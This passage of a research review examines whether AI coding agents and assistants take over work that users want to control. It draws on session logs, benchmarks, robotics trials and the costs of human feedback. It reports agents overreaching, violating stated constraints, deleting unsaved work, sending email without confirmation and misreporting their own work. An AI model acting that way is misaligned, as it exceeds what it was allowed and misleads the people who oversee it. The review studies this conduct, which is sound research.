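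Larger commercial models over-edited too, but adding one instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. They also repaired slightly more bugs with the instruction. Much of the over-editing is therefore default behavior rather than a limit on what the models can do.

These experiments support part of the benchmark explanation, but they don't clearly distinguish it from Ellis and colleagues' claim. A reward for passing tests doesn't depend on who did the work, and a reward inferred from finished programs could easily have the same fault. The experiments do count against the idea that reinforcement learning inherently leads agents to take over the task, because the remedies also used reinforcement learning, with rewards that included more of what the user cared about.

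The evidence is mixed on whether models with the best benchmark scores overreach the most, as one might expect if the pursuit of those scores were the main cause. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful coding runs by 18 models on two benchmarks, removed each block of changed code in turn, and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to the share of its code that was needed (a correlation of −0.10). Two models that both solved about 81% of the tasks left 0.34 and 1.23 unneeded blocks per task. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to have a smaller share of needed code (−0.59).

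The same study suggests that longer code changes, a common sign of overreach, can be misleading. Wang and colleagues point out that agents' changes are consistently longer than developers'. Goel and colleagues confirm this on SWE-bench Verified, where the typical model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. A stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour reversed this result, putting the agents 4.5 points behind. Neither check involves a user, so they can identify code that the task did not require, but not necessary code that a developer would rather have written personally.

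## Do assistants take over in practice, and are people worse off when they do?

An agent can have a reason to take over and still rarely do it. The largest body of evidence comes from developers who publish logs of their sessions with coding agents. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About three in five took place in a code editor and the rest at the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

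### What developers object to

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and flagged episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, quoting the session as evidence. Many of the 29,896 candidates were wrong, often because the model had classed behaviour as a problem when the developer had not complained about it. A second pass with the same model removed 46% of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

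The model then labelled what had gone wrong. The columns below add up to more than 100% because one episode can have several labels.

| Kind of failure | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
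| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreached | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

These are shares of the episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back, not of sessions. Overreach appears in about 1,640 episodes, or eight for every 100 sessions. One session can contain several such episodes, so this method detected overreach in at most 8% of sessions. The real frequency is probably higher, because the logs don't record when a developer silently undoes an edit. Tang and colleagues expect overreach to draw a written complaint more reliably than a minor bug, which a developer may fix without comment. If so, overreach makes up a smaller share of all failures than of the recorded ones.

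Agents overreached mainly by treating a question about the code as permission to change it, or by expanding a narrow task with infrastructure that nobody had requested. In 39% of overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. Counting episodes with both problems only once, overreach and misreading together account for about a third of all episodes.

Violated constraints are the largest category, at 38.3%, but only some of them are takeovers. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. In other episodes, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, which is closer to passivity. Adding the whole category to the other figures would overstate how often agents take over.

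Most of these failures did little lasting harm. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting the project's history and deleting unsaved work. But agents corrected themselves unprompted in only 3.0% of the 1,504 episodes whose ending is visible. They fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, and left the developer to do the repair in 5.5%. For overreach, developers did the repair in 13.3% of episodes, the highest share of any category. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what it should take back.

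### How much of the agent's code do people keep?

Over a quarter of those sessions came from the first release of *SWE-chat*, a collection that has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. It links each session to the code the developer committed (saved to the project's history) and records which lines the agent wrote.

The share of agent-written code that survives into those commits was 44.3% in the April 2026 release and 59.4% in the September release, by the same measure, and both figures are in circulation. Agents may have improved in between, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

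The measure counts every line the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced. If an agent writes 100 lines and overwrites 10 of them, and the developer commits 60 of the remaining 90, this measure gives 60%. A second measure excludes the overwritten lines and gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. In the September data, the second measure was 65.4%.

Discarded code is weak evidence of takeover, since people also discard code because it is wrong or because they were trying something out. The figures also probably make the agents look better than they are, because the collection leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work.

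Interruptions are better evidence about control. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Pushback was about as common in "vibe coding", where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, as in sessions where the person wrote some or all of it. People who have an agent write nearly all their code apparently still want to influence what it writes.

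They are also especially likely to interrupt when the agent finishes planning and begins to carry out the plan. The action that marks this switch makes up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. This moment resembles the seventh block of the wall, where one decision fixes much of what follows. It is also a convenient time to object, because the agent has not yet changed any code.

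### Testing chat assistants for respect of control

Logs contain only the situations users happened to bring. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 25 models the same simulated requests and scored six behaviours that the researchers consider supportive of human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote the requests, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Each tested model replied once to each request, and the model o3 marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The table gives the average over all 25 models, as a percentage of full marks.

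| Behaviour | Situation in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long message contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
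| Encourage learning | A student wants guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The learning test comes closest to takeover as defined here, because the student has said which part of the work they want to do themselves. In one example, a student asks for help seeing why a statistic keeps falling as they add variables, "without directly explaining it". One model scored ten for replying with a guiding question and a small experiment to try, while another scored zero for explaining the answer. The typical reply across all models explained the reasoning step by step and then gave the answer.

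The test of important decisions is nearly the reverse, because the user asks the model to decide, gives reasons why it should, and promises to act on the result. A model that complies loses points. There may be good reasons to refuse, but a low score doesn't show that the model takes over decisions users want to keep.

The averages are also out of date, because the newest models tested were from 2025. Among these, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10%. Newer models did not improve on every behaviour, however. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

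People disagree about these behaviours too. When 468 crowdworkers marked 900 of the replies, an individual's marks agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Marks from o3 agreed better with the human average (0.58).

### Who should steer the guidewire?

None of this shows that people get worse results when an agent takes more control. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) measured results directly in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, using a task from stroke treatment, in which a doctor threads a thin wire through the arteries towards a clot in the brain. Thirteen participants, including ten specialists in such procedures and two medical students, steered a wire through a 3D-printed model of a real patient's arteries, from the aorta into one of two arteries in the neck. They watched the wire on X-ray.

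The wire can only move forward or back and turn, which made it easy to divide control between the person and an AI agent in several ways.

| Who controls the wire | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Participant, by hand | 100% |
| Participant, through a robot | 95% |
| Participant, through the robot, with AI advice on a screen | 92–97% |
| AI turns the wire, participant advances it | 92–97% |
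| AI advances the wire, participant turns it | 38% |
| AI steers one fixed stretch of the route | 92% |
| AI steers whenever the participant holds down a button | 97% |
| AI alone | 23% |

Removing the person clearly hurt performance here, but the size of the drop depends on this particular agent. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it succeeded in 81% of runs, and had never controlled the real robot. Small errors in control and tracking probably built up over the long route under real friction and delay. A better agent could narrow or close the gap.

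The two modes that split turning from advancing are more informative, because they used the same agent and the same people. When the AI advanced the wire, it could push forward before the participant had finished turning the tip, and it trapped the wire in wrong branches. When the participant advanced the wire, they could wait just before a fork until the AI had turned the tip the right way. Sharing therefore worked when the person controlled the movement that committed the wire to a branch. The agent did not take the person's intentions into account in either mode, so an agent trained to do so might have worked even when it controlled the advance.

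Fischer and colleagues conclude that human control can make an imperfect AI usable. That seems right, but the participants hardly needed the AI. They succeeded in 95% of runs when they controlled the robot without it, and no shared mode was significantly faster or led to significantly fewer wrong turns. Working by hand took a median of 29 seconds, against 64 with the robot and no AI, but participants always did the manual runs last, after practising. They rated their workload lowest in the modes that let the AI steer fully for a while, but the differences between individual modes were not statistically significant.

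Eleven of the doctors ranked the modes, and eight put manual control first. Two preferred handing over full control for part of the route, and one ranked that option last. With the button, participants often let the AI steer at the start and released the button when the wire entered the wrong branch. The AI didn't learn from human demonstrations, so these results apply to sharing control but not to imitation learning.

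### Minding a good result

A person can also lose something when the agent does its work well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and send emails. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how well it had done and whether it should have asked before acting.

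In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, yet the wish to be asked first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Every student mentioned the missing confirmation. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it without permission.

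One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. People may not know that they want to keep a choice until the agent has made it, so an agent can take over even when it follows the literal request.

The stakes alone did not explain the reaction. Choosing the right file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes, but the agent only named the file, and the student could check it before submitting. An email reaches someone else and can't be unsent. The two tasks differ in several ways, though, so the study can't establish which difference mattered. The email task also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. The questionnaire included a question about the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints.

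With household robots, people seem to care who is in charge as well as how much the robot does. Yang, Patel and colleagues (*Preserving Sense of Agency*, 2025) showed 21 people a video of a robot, described four ways of running it, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much in control they would feel with each. The statistical model fitted to their answers gives 3.4 for a robot that the user drives remotely, 2.5 for one that learns from the user's own demonstrations, 1.5 for a fully autonomous robot from a manufacturer, and about 1.4 for one that a hired professional drives remotely. The last robot has no autonomy, but the user still gives up control to a stranger.

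People mostly favoured one of the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery. The participants were all between 18 and 34, and most had been to university. None of them used the robot, so they were predicting how control would feel.

Trials with disabled users better reflect real need, and their results are mixed. Wheelchair users in Kane Styler and colleagues' trial were almost evenly split between preferring automatic grasping and preferring the joystick, although the joystick was slower and less successful. Zhou and colleagues' participant with quadriplegia preferred to control the robotic arm himself. Yang and colleagues cite work on robot-assisted feeding and on a navigation aid for blind travellers in which users also wanted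 to control parts of the movement themselves. They also cite a grasping experiment in which giving the system more autonomy improved performance but weakened people's sense of agency.

The wheelchair users who chose the joystick were slower and less successful with it, but they preferred it and, by their own ranking, would have been worse off without it. Neither option suited everyone in the group, so a developer who offered only one would have made about half of them worse off.

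A weaker sense of control might also affect people's health over time. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better physical and mental health in older adults. That research did not study robots, and the link may exist because healthier people feel more in control.

### People who want to hand everything over

Many users want the agent to do the whole job. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks of use of the chatbot Claude, using a language model to rate how far the person or the AI had led the work. The person led in 72% of conversations, and the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The AI's share was 58.7% for making slide decks and 53.3% for converting documents to another format, but 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

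Delegation is thus most common where mistakes are easy to spot and fix. But nearly every kind of task included conversations at both ends of the scale, so an assistant can't tell from the task alone how much its user wants to hand over. The ratings also don't measure whether people had as much control as they wanted. The classification was checked only lightly, since the researchers adjusted each question's instructions until the model matched their own labels on just ten conversations. The data also exclude Claude's coding and office agents, where delegation may well be more common.

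Assistants often take over in coding. Vibe coding made up 41% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, and its share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. But when Pochampally and colleagues asked 64 students how they liked to work with automated systems, only 6% chose full delegation, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% preferred to do most of the work themselves. The findings may differ because people say they want more control than they actually exercise, or because the students had less routine work in mind.

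Full delegation has its own drawbacks. In *SWE-chat*, 100 committed lines cost a median of $2.71 and took 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote all the code (vibe coding), compared with $0.92 and 5.5 minutes when the person and the agent both wrote code. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in commits written by both and 0.12 in commits the person wrote alone.

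Delegating may not have caused these differences, because people with less experience, or with throwaway projects, may be more likely to let the agent write everything. The cost difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project, but they could not adjust for skill. The timings also leave out any coding that people did before or after the session, which is the work that delegation is supposed to save. Someone who knowingly chooses to delegate has not suffered a takeover, even if the code is worse.

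### Do stronger agents need less correcting?

Perhaps the complaints will fade as agents improve. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tasks they could replay with different agents. A language model plays the original user and is told what that user wanted and what made them step in. After each agent turn, it either sends a message or stays silent. The researchers count each explicit correction as 1 and each softer hint as 0.2.

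Across seven models, those that solved more tasks needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 63% of runs and needed 1.38 corrections per run, while the weakest, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real sessions, where complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026 and overreach made up a shrinking share of those complaints.

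This is good evidence that capable agents spare people some work. If an agent takes over because it guesses wrongly, better guessing should reduce the harm. But seven models is a small sample, and the benchmark doesn't separate overreach from ordinary mistakes. Its simulated user wants finished code and has no wish to write any of it. The researchers also left out sessions in which the person had written most of the final change, and those people may mind takeover most. On this kind of benchmark, an agent that always guessed the wall's design correctly would get a perfect score even if the builder had wanted to choose the design.

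As agents get better, people may check them less, and some will approve of a conversation that leaves them with less say over their own decisions. If people correct an agent less often, it could be because the agent knows what they want or because they have stopped checking. In the vibe-coding sessions, users kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when both wrote code, and the researchers could not tell whether the code was better or users checked it less carefully.

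### Is the training method to blame?

The field studies can't show how training affects whether assistants take over, because they don't compare agents that differ only in how they were trained. Most of the logs that Tang and colleagues used don't record which model was used. In those that do, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses. Such models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning on tests, so a log of their behaviour doesn't show which stage produced it.

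Tang and colleagues found that faulty code and wrong diagnoses make up a falling share of complaints, while violated constraints and misreported work make up a rising share. They suggest this is because developers reward agents for code that passes tests, since respect for a user's constraints is harder to measure. This fits the view that agents neglect whatever benchmarks leave out, whichever method trained them. But the total rate of complaints was falling, so agents may not have broken constraints more often.

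Training choices may affect how models behave in the chat tests. One company's models fell from about 90% to below 25% between two generations, which is hard to explain by ability because the older models could already do what the test required. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect a tension between training models to follow instructions and training them to support people's agency, but they did not train any models to test this. Small changes in wording can also affect behavior. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked far fewer clarifying questions after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

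Where the training method is known, the results don't show a simple link between imitation and taking over. The agent that failed in the arteries was not trained by imitation, and the assistant that imitated human builders in Minecraft did too little instead of too much. In the household survey, people expected to feel more in control of a robot that copied their own demonstrations than of one that arrived already programmed. Whom an agent imitates may matter more than whether it imitates at all. The survey can't confirm this, because only the robot that learned from the user was described as having a controller for taking over whenever the user was dissatisfied.

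## What does the human feedback cost?

People may feel more in control of a robot that learned from their own demonstrations, but they have to give those demonstrations. Every method of teaching an agent takes people's time, from a keypress to ten minutes of steering a robot for one example. These differences in time help explain why developers have plenty of some kinds of evidence about people and very little of others.

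### An hour of driving a robot

Developers usually record robot demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer saves the camera images and the commands. Strong, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sem2Real*, needed about 48 seconds per demonstration for tasks such as setting a mug on a coffee machine, including the time to put the objects back. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, collected 38 demonstrations per person-hour. Each of their sessions occupied two people, so the robot produced 76 demonstrations an hour, or one every 47 seconds, which is nearly the same rate as in *Real2Sem2Real*.

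People work much faster with their own hands. Lee and colleagues also filmed people doing the same kind of task by hand in front of a fixed camera. This takes one person and no robot, and it produced 214 episodes per person-hour.

The time gap between teleoperation and demonstrating by hand is larger on difficult tasks. *RoboPaint* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed trained operators collecting 100 successful demonstrations of each of six tasks. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took about an hour and a half by teleoperation, and 35 minutes when operators did it by hand, wearing gloves with sensors. Folding clothes took 16 hours by teleoperation and 3 hours by hand.

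At these rates, 1,000 demonstrations would take the following time.

| Method | Task | Hours for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, one operator (Strong and colleagues) | Moving mugs and similar objects | 13 |
| Teleoperation, counting both people (Lee and colleagues) | Pick and place | 26 |
| Teleoperation (Fan and colleagues) | Folding clothes | 160 |
| Filming a person's hands (Lee and colleagues) | Pick and place | 5 |
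| Working by hand in sensor gloves (Fan and colleagues) | Folding clothes | 30 |

The number of demonstrations a developer needs depends on where the policy starts. According to Strong and colleagues, Diffusion Policy, a common method of behaviour cloning, needs on the order of a hundred demonstrations per task, while developers pretrain general-purpose robot models on more than a million recordings. Recording a million demonstrations at 48 seconds each would take one operator almost seven years of full-time work.

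Video of human hands has to be converted before it can serve as robot data. Lee and colleagues use one pair of networks to redraw the video with the robot's hands in place of the person's, and another to infer the commands that would produce the movement. Converting a 15-second video takes nearly 12 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), so 1,000 videos would save about 22 hours of human work but use 193 hours of computing. The networks also needed nearly nine hours of teleoperated recordings to learn what the robots look like, and the comparison of person-hours leaves these out.

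The videos still gave better results for less human time. With 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks, which took 5.3 person-hours, a policy succeeded in 47% of trials. With 100 converted videos of each task, which took 1.9 person-hours, it succeeded in 52%. Each video helped less than a teleoperated demonstration, since 50 videos per task gave only 36%. Using 50 of each per task took 6.2 person-hours and raised success to 71%, so a developer who already has the demonstrations gains a lot from less than an hour of extra filming.

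### When do generated demonstrations become cheaper?

Software can also generate demonstrations in a simulated copy of the workplace. This takes a long time to set up but only seconds for each demonstration afterwards. Generation becomes faster than teleoperation once the number of demonstrations exceeds

(set-up time) / (teleoperation time per demonstration − generation time per demonstration).

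In *DREAM* (2026), Sato, Matsushima and colleagues build the simulated copy from a short video and use a planning program to work out how the robot could do the task. For putting a block in a bowl, set-up took 36 minutes and generation became faster after 73 demonstrations. For putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, the figures were 95 minutes and 168 demonstrations. Strong and colleagues start from one video of a person doing the task and vary the objects in simulation. Their set-up takes about 26 minutes and each generated demonstration takes 3.6 seconds, so generation becomes faster after about 35 demonstrations.

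These figures overstate the advantage of generation because they treat all demonstrations as equally useful. Strong and colleagues needed about 1,320 generated demonstrations to match a policy trained on 150 teleoperated ones. At their rates, generating these takes an hour and three quarters of elapsed time, compared with two hours for teleoperation. Generation mostly saves the developer's attention, because it needs a person for only about a minute. With 2,000 generated demonstrations, the policy placed the mug correctly in 90% of trials, compared with 62% for teleoperation. Part of this difference comes from variety, because the simulation included 16 mugs and 9 coffee machines, while the operators had used four of each.

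More generated data doesn't always help. Sato and colleagues trained two policies on each task and tested each in 15 trials. In three of the four cases, training on 1,000 generated demonstrations led to one more success than training on 100 teleoperated ones. In the fourth, a smaller model learning the fruit task succeeded once with generated data and four times with teleoperated data, and it stopped improving after 500 generated demonstrations. With equal numbers of demonstrations, Fan and colleagues' converted recordings led to 80% success on three simple tasks, compared with 100% for teleoperation.

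Data that is quick to collect may therefore work best as preparation for a small amount of data that is slower to collect. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, first trained a policy on 500 simulated and 500 human demonstrations of each task, which they could collect five times as fast as real robot data. The policy learned movements the robot can make from the simulation and what real rooms look like from the human recordings. They then fine-tuned it on 80 real robot demonstrations per task. In unfamiliar scenes, it succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained on the 80 real demonstrations alone. The fine-tuned policy had more data, but in a separate test with equal collection time, preparing with both simulated and human data still beat preparing with either alone by 35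 percentage points.

### What a budget buys in comparisons

Comparing two answers requires no robot, and either a person or a language model can do it. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 to $1.55. They base this on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to the cost of ordinary labour, and it excludes management.

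The synthetic pairs cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents each for summaries. One language model wrote the conversations and two candidate answers. Another compared the answers 32 times, and the majority decided the label. Nearly all the money went on these repeated judgements. For the helpfulness data, generating the text cost $16 and judging it cost $1,053.

For 100,000 pairs, then, a developer would pay $130,000 to $155,000 for human labels, or $1,000 to $1,900 for synthetic ones. Among real datasets, HelpSteer3, in which people compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines, has about 18,000 pairs, and a well-known set of comparisons between summaries has 93,000. Expert labour would cost more. If a programmer earned $60 an hour and took five minutes to compare two versions of a function, 100,000 comparisons would cost $500,000.

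Banerjee and colleagues then spent fixed sums on either human or synthetic data and used it to train three small open models, first by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then by DPO. For $400, they could buy 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones. They scored each model by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

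Most of the improvement in helpfulness from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Spending more then had little effect or made the models less helpful. One model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose from $400 to $1,000. Human data from HelpSteer3 barely changed the models at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 (10,000 pairs) it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

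For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. One model reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons, while its best result with synthetic data was 72%. A very small budget for human labels can also be worse than none. Another model won 41% of the time before training but only 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%.

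A human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the budget on human labels still buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues tried spending 95% to 99% of the budget on human labels and the rest on synthetic ones. In nearly every case, the average result was worse than spending the whole budget on the better source.

The results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Language models both labelled the synthetic pairs and scored the final answers, which may favour the synthetic data. However, the labelling and scoring used different models, and the scoring model agreed with two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

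Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that human checking of training data improved a reward model much more than checking by language models. They started from a model that scored 71.0 on average across a set of benchmarks, and tried different ways of checking new comparisons before adding them to its training data. Checking by people raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for checking by language models.

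How carefully people worked made a large difference. In a separate test, the same annotators checked three similar batches under different conditions.

| What annotators had to work with | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other AI models, under a strict protocol | 3.2 |

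The two studies are compatible if cheap labels are enough to teach an untrained model the basics and careful human labels matter more after that. Careful labels presumably take longer, so a low price per pair can be a false economy. Liu and colleagues used their careful labels to help language models label more pairs, giving the models similar human-labelled examples to consult. This added 0.9 points compared with letting the models judge unaided. They eventually curated 26 million pairs this way, far more than people could have checked.

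### Asking fewer and better questions

The answer to one comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A demonstration can carry much more. If someone who never makes mistakes places a block in one of 1,000 equally likely positions, that action gives about 10 bits. If all 10^400 possible Minecraft houses were equally likely, identifying one by comparisons alone would take at least 1,300 answers. But demonstrating takes longer than answering, and some users of a robot arm can't demonstrate the task at all.

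An agent can save people's time by choosing which comparisons to request. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a standard rule that picks the question with the largest value of

(uncertainty about the answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's reward).

In the ten-block example, suppose the agent shows the person a finished wall of each design and asks which they prefer. It believes they want design A with probability 0.6, and it expects their answer to match their goal 88% of the time. Its uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. Because people make mistakes, 0.53 bits would remain even if it knew which design they wanted, so the answer provides an average of 0.45 bits of information about their goal. If the agent instead asks about two walls of design A in different colours, and the person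 has no colour preference, the answer is harder to predict, with a full bit of uncertainty, but it provides no information about their goal because all of that uncertainty is noise.

When the reward model is a neural network, the agent has to consider many possible versions of it. A question is useful if each version predicts the answer confidently but the predictions differ. Training many separate networks is slow, so Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty in only 200 numbers that summarise the weights, draw 100 versions from them, and update the numbers after each answer. In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four other methods and trained about five times as fast as a set of separate networks.

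Zhou and Biyik also tried two other rules, which picked the questions on which the sampled models disagreed most or those with the least predictable answers. Only the rule above did at least as well as choosing questions at random for all five methods.

These savings are less certain with real people, because a program that fitted the assumed human model answered most of the questions. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted the labels well. They attribute this to differences between people's preferences. Such differences are less of a problem for an assistant with a single user. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

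Liu and colleagues use a simpler version of the idea at a much larger scale. To focus labelling where the reward model is weakest, they test the current model on human-labelled pairs and look for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. They add up to eight new pairs for each wrong answer. For a correct answer, they add fewer the more confident the model was.

### Why helping costs more to teach

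The cheap robot data described above show one person, or a planning program, doing a task alone. Recordings of help cost more because they need two people, and the helper must not know the goal. A thousand ten-minute sessions would take 333 hours of people's time, twice as much as the same number of solo sessions.

Recordings of people working with an agent also go out of date when the developer changes the agent, because people react to what it does. Recordings of people building alone don't have this problem. Suppose a developer has recordings of people working with an agent that places the six shared blocks and then waits, and now wants to try one that guesses the seventh. The old recordings show where people put the seventh block themselves, but not whether they would replace a wrong block, settle for the other design or switch the agent off. The earlier calculation that guessing and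 watching saves 9.2 actions depends on the assumption that people always replace a wrong block.

Small changes to an agent add up over a long session. If a new agent had a 90% chance of matching the old one at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match it throughout only 12% of recorded 20-step sessions and 0.5% of 50-step sessions. The developer can still use each recording up to the first difference, but it doesn't show how the person would react to the new behaviour.

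A good human model can fill some of these gaps, for instance by predicting that someone who wants design B will remove a block that fits only A. But recordings of solo work can't show how much people mind being interrupted, or whether they start accepting suggestions without checking them. To find that out, the developer has to test the new agent with people.

Reinforcement learning makes human feedback expensive because an agent that learns to help needs someone to help in every practice session, whereas an agent that fixes bugs alone can practise against automatic tests. If training took 100,000 sessions of five minutes, people would spend more than 8,000 hours on it, which would cost about $167,000 at $20 an hour. DAgger is expensive for the same reason, since it needs a live expert. Simulated users are far cheaper, but they are only useful if they react as real people would.

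### Labels from ordinary use

A deployed assistant gets feedback at almost no extra cost, because people react to it as they work. If only 1% of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's completion model led to an acceptance or a rejection, Cursor would get four million labels a day. Buying that many from crowdworkers at $1.30 per label would cost over $5 million. The labels also stay current, because people are reacting to the version of the agent they are using.

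Chatbot companies collect comparisons in a similar way. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects a hired annotator knows nothing about. But companies don't pay users to be careful and can't check them with test questions, as they can with hired annotators.

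Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better. If people who pay attention prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where η is 1 for someone who always judges carefully and 0 for someone who clicks at random. With μ at 0.7, a careful user would pick the better model about 17 or 18 times in 25 comparisons and a careless one 12 or 13 times, give or take two or three. The company can estimate each user's attentiveness from such counts and discard the labels of those who seem careless. It first has to estimate μ, which Cai and Li suggest doing with a few dozen expert labels. The counts alone can't separate the two quantities, because an attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ at 1 would both pick the better model 60% of the time.

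The method also assumes that the better model is better to the same degree for everyone. If it isn't, someone with unusual needs who often prefers the weaker model's answers will look careless, and the company will throw away the labels that show what that person wants.

An acceptance or rejection provides less information than a comparison between two visible answers. It applies only to the suggestion that appeared, so a rejection doesn't show what would have been better, though what the programmer types next may show it. If the agent shows nothing, it gets no reaction to learn from. To find out whether people would welcome a different kind of help, the developer has to try it on them, and users have to put up with the attempts that fail.

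Collecting feedback on code completions usually distracts the user for only a moment. A robot arm that tries an unfamiliar movement near someone's face can hurt them. The arm also gets far fewer user reactions to learn from. If its user asked for 50 automatic grasps a day, collecting 100,000 reactions would take more than five years.

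## How reliable is the human feedback?

A label shows which output one person preferred, but the developer wants to know which output would help the user, and the two can differ. Raters disagree with each other, can't see everything the agent did, and usually judge before the results are known. The agent learns whatever earns their approval. More labels will average out careless mistakes but leave most other errors in place, and training longer on those labels can make the problem worse.

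### When raters disagree

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three computer science doctoral students label every pair of outputs for a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The students had detailed guidelines and a written criterion for each pair, and they could declare a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. People who are asked only which answer is better probably disagree more, as Sturgeon and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they marked chatbot replies.

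Some disagreement comes just from careless mistakes, which more labels can correct. If three raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five raters, it is right 94% of the time.

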